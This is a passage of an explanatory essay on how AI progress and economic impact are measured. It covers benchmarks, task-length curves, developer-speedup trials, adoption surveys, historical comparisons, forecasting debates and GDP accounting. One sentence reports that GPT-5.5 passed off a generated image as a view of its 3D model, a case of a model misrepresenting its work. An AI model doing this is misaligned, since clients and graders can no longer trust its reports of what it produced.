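The choice between the best model and a typical one makes much more difference to the level of performance, but hardly any to the pace of progress. In Hinchcliffe's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, about half of Fable 5.2's score. Both models therefore fail on about four projects in five. But both had already passed the July record, so they were only about four months behind Fable 5.2.

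Weighting projects by price changes the results again. Manus completed 2.5% of the original projects, but those projects made up only 1.2% of what clients would have paid for all of them, because it succeeded on cheaper jobs. Grok 4 completed five projects worth a total of $858, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five worth $1,280.

Grading so many files by hand is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%, then used it on two newer models. The judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human graders passed 8.3% and 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had presented a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it would have shown a sixfold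 improvement, compared with the two-and-a-half-fold improvement that human graders found.

### Success at every task length

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, April 2026, revised July) covers a much wider range of work with a lighter test. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks and kept those with a text component on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks, had 41 language models answer them, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the job.

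The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would probably judge it. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and usable without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that mark, 49.7% matched an average worker, and 27% were better than that. The 60% is higher than the best score on either of the other tests in autumn 2025, partly because every answer was short text and the instructions contained all the necessary information.

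The title refers to two ways in which AI could advance. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, and then do the same with longer ones. In a rising tide, they improve on short and long tasks together. To find out which was happening, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve,

log-odds of success = *α* + *δR* + *β* log₁₀ *T*,

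where *T* is the time a person needs, *R* the model's release date, *δ* the yearly improvement and *β* the effect of length. A steep curve produces waves and a flat one a tide.

Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer, with a slope (*β*) of about −0.27. Making a task ten times as long lowers the chance of success by 6.6 percentage points from a starting point of 60%. METR's original data on software and research tasks gave a slope of −1.08, which would mean a drop of about 26 points. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length.

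Because the curve is so flat, a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. In spring 2024 the leading models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and fifteen months later they succeeded on about 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months over that period. At that rate, the length of tasks that models completed 60% of the time grew from an hour and a half to about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Both descriptions follow from one fitted curve, but the growth in task length sounds far more dramatic than the rise in success rate.

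Task length doubles every |*β*| log₁₀ 2 / *δ* years, so a flatter curve gives a shorter doubling time for the same yearly improvement *δ*. A doubling time of 2.7 months and a *β* of −0.27 imply a *δ* of about 0.36. With the same improvement and a curve as steep as METR's, the doubling time would have been four times as long, or nearly 11 months. If the curve were almost perfectly flat, even a negligible improvement would give an extremely short doubling time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

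The paper's results for higher-quality work support this choice. For work better than an average person's, task length doubled every 1.6 months, so progress seems faster than at the minimal standard. But the failure rate would take 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimal standard, so by that measure progress was slower. The paper calls progress at the higher standards "even faster" and cites both sets of figures, although only the task-length figures support that description.

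Unlike a success rate, which is still bounded, the yearly change in log-odds has no upper or lower limit. It also doesn't depend on the slope, but few readers would know how to interpret a value of 0.36.

The flat curve is good evidence against applying METR's horizons to office work in general. Errors in the reported task times could flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. The Remote Labor Index shows no decline with length either. Mertens and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about the current pace, because it tested no models from after autumn 2025 and so predates the big gains on freelance projects. It also excluded work that requires opening files, using software or dealing with other people, where waves might still occur. The projection that models will manage most of these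 text tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030 assumes the earlier pace continues.

### Checking the work takes time too

All these tests ask whether AI can finish a job alone. Most people who use it at work want help with a job they remain responsible for, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time saved if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task by hand when it isn't good enough. The expected time is

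*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to check its work, *w* its win rate and *H* the time the expert would need alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109.

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, but counting the time spent checking and redoing its work, an expert with GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as one without it. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert was slower than without any AI. On these figures, a model has to win about 28% of the time before trying it saves time. A model that won 74% of the time and worked as fast as GPT-5 would make the expert 1.8 times as fast, and a perfect one 3.6 times, because someone still spends 109 minutes checking. The estimate slightly understates the benefit of AI, since an expert could often repair a weak result instead of starting again. But it also leaves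 out the harm from serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic.

METR directly measured how AI assistance affected developers' speed in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

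The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This is a strong reason to be cautious about any figure based on people's impressions, including the surveys of researcher uplift inside AI companies. Waiting for an agent may feel easier than writing code, and people can mistake less effort for less time. It is also hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

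Differences in experience help explain the apparent conflict between the slowdown and METR's finding from the same months that models could do hour-long software tasks about half the time. METR's time horizons compare AI with people who are new to the code, while these developers knew their projects extremely well. They had less to gain from a tool with less knowledge of the project, and they could see more of its faults. The slowdown is an average over sixteen such experts, so it doesn't estimate the effect for beginners or on the tasks that suit AI best.

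METR repeated the experiment with more developers and newer tools, and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although the margin of error for both groups included a slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

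Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused a problem for the trial. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten three-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to one hour each and leave the others unchanged. Across all ten, AI would save a third of the time. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 11%.

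Randomisation can't correct this bias, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomised. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. That is likely, but it assumes the developers could tell which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, they badly misjudged AI's average effect, though they may still have been right about which tasks suited it better than others.

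Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three tasks would each take two hours by hand, a developer who gives them to three agents and finishes them all in three hours has halved the total time. But timed separately, each task took three hours, 50% longer than by hand.

METR is now exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' records. These records cover all of a developer's work with agents, including tasks the developer would have kept out of a trial. But they do not show how long the work would have taken without agents, so a person or a model has to make the kind of estimate that the randomised trial was designed to avoid.

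## Counting who uses AI

Economists use surveys to estimate how many firms and workers use AI, and the answer depends heavily on whom they ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compared three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of workers used it in their jobs, and about 78% of the workforce worked for employers that used it.

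### Five adoption rates for the same months

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys firms every two weeks. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives, which gives large employers more weight.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
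|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | October 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

The first two rows differ because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until October 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a company that used AI only for advertising or accounting could truthfully answer no. In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate immediately jumped from about 10% to 17%. A rise that large would have taken nearly two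 years at the previous year's pace of 3.9 percentage points a year.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* welcomes the new wording because back-office work is real work. But it also quotes a Census economist's objection that the change made it impossible to track growth from 2023 onwards. The new question gives a better estimate of how many firms use AI but makes it harder to tell how fast that number is growing.

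The wording of the question matters less than European data had suggested. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. About five times as many European firms say yes as use AI in production. Applying this ratio to the US figure for early 2025, the St. Louis Fed estimated that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. By October the same method would have given 45%, but only 17% of firms said yes to the new US question. The St. Louis Fed suspects that firms recognise more of their own AI use when they see a list, and two special Census surveys with longer lists did find higher rates. That may well be right, but the European ratio clearly does not apply to the US question.

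*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gets both 18% and 32% from the same answers, first by counting firms and then by weighting them by employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce, so weighting by employees gives them far more influence on the result. They also use AI more. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts their rate at 37%, compared with 17% to 20% for all firms between December 2025 and May 2026. In August, Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* still showed this pattern, with rates ranging from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

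The Census Bureau's figure of 32% of the workforce at firms that use AI probably leaves out a good deal of casual use, since 41% of workers use AI in their jobs and 35% had used it in the previous week. Some employees use chatbots without telling anyone, and about a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. A manager may also not count a few staff drafting emails with ChatGPT as the firm using AI.

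The executives' figure is 46 points higher than the Census Bureau's, even though both are weighted by number of employees. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted are the biggest reason the surveys disagree. That explanation works for the gap between 18% and 41%, but weighting the Census data by employment closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. Allen's other explanations must therefore account for more of that larger gap. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports answers to the same questions from four countries, where 69% of firms said they used some kind of AI but only 41% used language models to generate text, the most common application.

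The surveys also differ on how fast AI use is growing. In the year to September 2025, the share of firms using AI grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points. In the year to November, the share of workers using it grew by 31%, or 9.7 percentage points. Firms seem to have been catching up if growth is measured in percent, but the gap between the two shares widened because the share of workers rose by more percentage points.

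### Payments and user counts

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures AI use by what its customers buy instead of by survey. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found that 50.4% of businesses paid for AI in March, compared with a government estimate of 18.9%. TechInformed reported that the share was 56% by July, based on data from more than 70,000 businesses.

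Payment records do not depend on anyone's memory or on how they understand the word "AI". But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms, and companies that use a newer financial service are probably more willing than most to try AI. Payment records also include unused subscriptions and leave out the use of free chatbots. Ramp changed its method between the two reports, so the rise from March to July is not a reliable measure of growth.

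AI companies count the users of their own products. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated that 10% of the US population used ChatGPT every week just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months later. In March 2025, 7.4% used it on a given day, so the choice between weekly and daily users changes the result by a factor of about four. These figures come from actual use, but they cover one company's product and don't separate work from other uses, such as homework and recipes.

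### From users to working hours

An adoption rate counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who works with AI all day. In Allen's figures for November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. A year earlier, the figures were 31% and 9%, so daily users made up about 29% of users in both years. Many more workers used AI, but the typical user does not seem to have used it more often, even though the models had improved a great deal.

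Measuring AI use by share of working hours gives a much smaller number than counting users. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of US adults under 65 used generative AI in late 2024, but that people used it in only 1% to 5% of all working hours. Respondents reported saving time equal to 1.4% of total hours.

Most of a firm's employees can use AI while spending little of their working time on it. Consider an imaginary firm with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total. Fifteen of them use AI for an hour every workday, or 75 hours a week between them. Another 20 use it for an hour a week, and 25 use it for 15 minutes a week. Together, these 60 employees use AI for about 101 hours a week, so 60% of the employees use AI, but for only about 2.5% of the firm's working time.

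| | Employees using AI | Hours with AI per week | Share of working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 60% | 101 | 2.5% |
| Next year, if the other 40 try it for 15 minutes a week | 100% | 111 | 2.8% |
| Next year, if the 15 daily users go from one hour a day to four | 60% | 326 | 8.2% |

A survey that counts AI users would show a large increase if everyone tried AI, even though very little had changed, but it would show no increase if existing daily users quadrupled their hours.

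Hours are also a flawed measure now that agents can work unattended. A programmer might spend ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then runs all night. Counting only the ten minutes makes AI look marginal, but counting the whole night has the same problem as OpenAI's figures for running time.

Spending is similarly uneven, though each firm counts once towards the 56%. TechInformed reports that in Ramp's data the median firm that pays for AI spends $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% of adopters is $7,401. If a subscription costs $20, the first amount buys three subscriptions for every five employees. The second might pay a modest salary for one extra member of staff per existing employee.

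In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp announced a shift from counting businesses that use AI to measuring AI spending per employee, because the share of businesses using AI was rapidly approaching 100%. An adoption rate can't exceed 100%, so it can saturate like a benchmark. But the rate was near 100% only among Ramp's own customers and by Ramp's own definition of adoption. That same summer, the Census Bureau found that only about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI.

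### The personal computer, the internet and the starting date

Claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology often go back to work by Bick and colleagues, who date each technology from its first mass-market product. They use ChatGPT, released in November 2022, for generative AI and the IBM PC, released in 1981, for the personal computer (PC). Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that by August 2024, nearly 40% of US adults under 65 had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the PC 20% after three, the earliest point with data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the claim with a newer figure of about 53% within three years.

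AI's lead over the PC is much smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports workplace adoption of 28% for AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three. In their 2024 working paper, Bick and colleagues wrote that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the PC. The later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, with somewhat higher figures for late 2024, changed this to "faster than". The workplace lead depends on which survey round the researchers use, so it is too small to support claims of a historic record, though the lead in overall use is much better supported.

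Measuring adoption from the first mass-market product makes sense if the question is how quickly people take up something they can buy, but it leaves out the years between an invention and a product. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures from that point and reports that the internet took about five years to reach an adoption rate similar to AI's in 2024, and the PC about 12. The count can also start at an underlying invention. For generative AI, that might be the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. For the internet, it might be ARPANET, the US research network that began operating in 1969, and for the PC, the first commercial microprocessor, which Intel released in 1971.

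| Technology | First mass-market product | Years to a similar rate | Underlying invention | Years to a similar rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2022 | 2 | 2017 | 7 |
| Internet | 1995 | 5 | 1969 | 31 |
| PC | 1981 | 12 | 1971 | 22 |

AI comes first on both counts, but its lead over the PC shrinks from six times to about three, while its lead over the internet grows. Language models are neural networks, and if the count starts with an early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, AI took 66 years and comes last. There is no neutral rule for choosing which invention began a technology, so anyone who counts this way can get nearly any ranking.

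A growth chart that stops too early can mislead as much as one that starts too late. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised it in September 2025 in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The other services had reasons to grow more slowly, since social networks are of little use until friends join, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged for a subscription. ChatGPT then apparently took another year to get from 100 million to 200 million users, so its growth fell from about 50 million users a month to 8 million. Their criticism is right, but the slow year was no better a guide to later growth. Epoch's estimates show that weekly use in the US tripled in about six months to spring 2025.

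Price also complicates the comparison. A basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, which is more than $5,000 in today's money. ChatGPT was free, and it ran on phones and computers that people already owned, over connections they already paid for. AI therefore spread quickly partly because those devices had already spread, more slowly, before it. Buying a PC was also probably a stronger sign that a family meant to use it than trying a chatbot once, which took only a few minutes.

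AI adoption is real even though access is cheap, and the low price is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than the PC did. But it also makes the number of users weaker evidence of large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply. They think it quite possible that AI adoption has been much slower than PC adoption after adjusting for cost and hours of use. This is only a conjecture, because the passage gives no figure for how many hours early PC users spent on their computers.

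### Why capable models may change little for years

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the adoption figures because of a broader theory about technology, which they set out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

According to the theory, inventing new AI methods, making products, and adopting those products each happen at their own speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits adoption into early use and adaptation, and gives a different kind of evidence for each stage.

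| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps | Unreliable results, and the last details of making a tool work |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and concern about safety |
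| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, laws and norms |

Much of the disagreement about pace arises because people take their evidence from different rows. A new model can raise benchmark scores the day it comes out, but a hospital that wants to use it must first find a product that fits its records, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan compares this delay with the electrification of factories, where the full gain came only after owners reorganised their plants around the new source of power.

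The stages also affect each other. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to put them on roads to learn what went wrong, and safety limited how fast they could do that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same elsewhere, since AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Slow adoption would then slow invention too.

Some critics of adoption statistics argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but that doesn't show how many use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Most US doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a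 diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The example of reasoning models supports the theory less than it appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor note that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Use rose because OpenAI had removed a menu, not because users had overcome a slow learning curve. A better product can remove some barriers that look like human habit, but a forecaster cannot easily tell in advance which ones. Software updates are much less likely to remove barriers such as liability law and hospital budgets.

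The theory is also hard to test with news about models. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers became more receptive to their essay after the disappointment over GPT-5, because they predict gradual change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By the same reasoning, no benchmark result can count against their theory, and because it covers decades, critics can check little of it in any one year.

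### Two forecasts that part company inside the laboratory

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* came out in the same month as the essay. It describes recursive self-improvement inside a few companies, which hardly depends on wide adoption. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that superintelligence in the scenario emerges in relative isolation in a research lab, while progress in the essay comes from going back and forth between research and use in the world. If the scenario is right, it makes little difference whether 18% or 78% of firms have adopted AI, because the adopters who matter are a few thousand researchers who already use it heavily.

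AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects six claims from the essay, the first of which is that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

In November 2025 both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work independently at least as well as the best people. They agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, spreading gradually as industries come to trust it, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed that models might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be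 unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but it was doing so within a year, at least in mathematics.

Their remaining differences are large:

- Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI cannot come out of a laboratory alone, because it needs feedback from the world. The *AI 2027* authors expect it soon after AI automates AI research.
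- Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The median dates for strong AGI among three of the *AI 2027* authors were 2030, 2033 and 2035.
- Both see a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but the *AI 2027* authors think it is smaller, and treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close automated research is.

Adoption surveys can't yet show which of the two views is right, since both expect gradual adoption before strong AGI. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, check their scenario against other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated in February that progress on its quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. An observer could call that a failed forecast, or remarkably fast progress given how extreme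 the forecast was.

Both groups published again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on METR's findings about Anthropic and forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would then rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and argued that people and institutions will limit the pace of change more than AI capabilities do. In their own tests, expert reviewers had firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

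Neither piece of evidence refutes the other group's view, since an agent may speed up a researcher's experiments long before it can write a paper worth publishing. But Narayanan and Kapoor have moved closer to the question central to *AI 2027*. In 2025 they hardly discussed AI that improves itself, though they acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Their new organisation plans to measure progress towards self-improving AI. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, but denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

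## AI in GDP and productivity figures

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output per hour worked, the usual measure of labour productivity, had risen only 2.1% over the year in the first estimate, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Together the two figures looked puzzling, because companies were spending enormous sums on AI, yet productivity did not seem to be growing any faster than before.

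Much of the gap between GDP growth and productivity growth disappears when both figures cover the same period. The 4.3% figure is one quarter's GDP growth, expressed as if it had continued for a year. In the three quarters before, GDP grew at annual rates of 0.2%, 2.1% and 2.2%, so growth over the whole year was about 2.2%, close to the rise in productivity.

Both figures have also been revised. The estimate of third-quarter growth rose from 3.4% to 4.3% in late November, and the second-quarter estimate had already risen from 1.5% to 2.2% in a month. President Trump alleged that the November change was deliberate and called for an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). The next growth estimate is due on 23 December. On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised*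 (2026) raised yearly productivity growth from 2.1% to 2.4% and annualised quarterly growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest in six years. Most estimates of AI's contribution to growth are smaller than these revisions.

Whether 2.4% is impressive depends on the comparison. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, much faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019) but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. ChatGPT came out nearly halfway through the period since 2019, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. Growth also varied by sector over the latest year, with productivity rising 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and falling 0.1% in manufacturing.

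Hours worked did not change in the third quarter, so all the growth in business output counted as productivity growth. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests the surge in productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month despite rapid economic growth. But output per hour rises whenever output grows and hours worked don't, whether or not AI is the reason.

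### How AI spending enters GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*,

where *C* is household consumption, *I* investment, *G* government spending, *X* exports and *M* imports. They subtract imports because the other terms already include them. When a company installs a $10 million server from Mexico, investment rises by $10 million, imports rise by $10 million, and GDP stays the same. The wages of the electricians who connect it do add to GDP.

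*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes several ways AI services can enter GDP. A household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre is an export. When an AI company rents computers to train a new model, the cost can count as investment in research. A car maker's subscription is an intermediate input, like steel. It raises the AI company's contribution to GDP but lowers the car maker's by the same amount, unless the car maker produces more.

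In an imaginary economy with a GDP of $30,000 billion, AI investment rises by $300 billion in one year and imports of AI equipment rise by $250 billion.

| Measure of AI's contribution | Amount | Points of growth | Share if GDP grows by $600 billion | Share if GDP grows by $320 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in AI investment | $300 billion | 1.0 | 50% | 94% |
| Rise in AI investment minus rise in AI imports | $50 billion | 0.2 | 8% | 16% |

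An economist could truthfully say that AI investment accounted for 94% of GDP growth or that AI added almost nothing. Most of the difference depends on whether imports are subtracted. The rest depends on total growth, because the same AI spending is a larger share of growth when the rest of the economy is weak.

### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

The Harvard economist Jason Furman started much of the argument with a post about the first half of 2025. *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*, in Tom's Guide, reports his calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth, and that GDP excluding them grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

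Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in 2026 that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. He explained, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that most of the equipment is imported, so the imports subtracted from GDP offset the investment added to it. According to Gizmodo, his colleague Joseph Briggs told the Washington Post that the idea that AI investment was boosting growth was so intuitive that people may not have examined it closely.

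Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy made the deduction for technology as a whole. For the first quarter of 2025, this reduced technology's contribution from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. They also calculated the contribution by adding up what technology industries produced instead of what people spent. Their figures and Furman's give three different estimates for the same six months.

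| Method | Share of US growth, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology investment, imports not deducted | 92% |
| Technology investment, imports deducted | about 28% |
| Value added by technology industries | about 40% |

The middle figure is the sum of the net contributions for the two quarters (0.3 and 0.6 points) divided by the sum of total growth (−0.6 and 3.8 points). The last figure is higher partly because it includes the earnings of existing data centres as well as spending on new ones. But it also includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

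Furman's arithmetic was correct, but it measured demand, and many people took it as a measure of American production. Hatzius's correction is right about hardware, but it is less clear that the total should be zero, because software investment is about three times as large and much less of it is imported. How much of that software counts as AI is a matter of judgment.

Deducting every imported computer also goes too far, since some are laptops for households and were never part of AI investment. In Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, three Federal Reserve economists therefore scale the deduction down by the share

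*w* = capital goods / (capital goods + consumer goods),

calculated from trade figures. If a country imports $900 billion of capital goods and $600 billion of consumer goods, they count 60% of its computer imports. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that their method gave AI a contribution of 0.73 points out of total growth of 2.1%, with net imports of computers and parts taking away 0.45. On that estimate, AI accounted for about a third of growth after the deduction and over half before it.

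Observers disagreed again, in the same way, about the strong third quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, linked the upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven investment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI investment and AI imports had both been larger than first thought, with effects on growth that roughly cancelled out. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reported an estimate that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 points off US growth, and concluded that AI was holding the economy back.

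Kommersant's conclusion is wrong because it counts the subtraction for imports but ignores the matching addition to investment. The two cancel out, so an imported server leaves GDP unchanged.

None of these calculations shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that data centres are taking construction workers away from other projects, and investment in other buildings has been falling since the start of 2025. If so, AI's contribution is smaller than the accounts suggest. But Baker also attributes much of the growth in consumption to AI-driven gains in share prices, which would make AI's contribution larger. An economist would need a model of the whole economy to say which effect is bigger.

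Carpinelli and colleagues also estimate how much sales of AI services could soon add to GDP. A rack of 72 leading AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, and cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one. Running it costs about $0.2 million. At full use and list prices, the rack pays for itself in under a year, so sales from new data centres could soon add as much to GDP as building them did. This depends on households, governments and foreigners buying most of the services. If American firms are the main buyers, most of the effect will appear in GDP only when those firms produce more.

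### What the accounts leave out

The US accounts have no separate category for AI. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, note that the underlying tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but combine AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. They have outlined a separate set of AI accounts but warn that collecting new official data for it would take many years. Until then, analysts must decide for themselves what to include. Company reports are also ambiguous. Amazon is usually the biggest investor among the technology companies, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

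GDP may also omit some American production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia. If the national accounts don't fully record the income from that design work as an export, they understate US output. In 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts tried to correct for problems of this kind. They estimated that AI had added $160 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, to the US economy since 2022, and that official GDP included only $45 billion of that (Fortune, 2025).

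Prices are a larger problem. To measure growth in real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index, and the result depends on how the index accounts for quality improvements. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year, mostly because better algorithms got more out of the same chips.

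Suppose AI production is 0.1% of GDP at the start of a year. If it grows 140% that year, it adds 0.14 percentage points to GDP growth, which is easy to overlook. If it grows 2,000%, it adds 2 points, about as much as the entire economy normally grows in a year. The 2,000% figure is a reasonable measure of how much AI the country produces, but a poor measure of how much better off people are, because someone who gets 21 times as much AI for the same money rarely gets 21 times the benefit.

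GDP omits most of the benefit from free services, since nobody pays for them. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users, which is 0.3% of GDP. People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so this is probably closer to an upper estimate. But the true value is clearly above zero, which is what GDP records for a free chatbot.

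### Acemoglu's estimate

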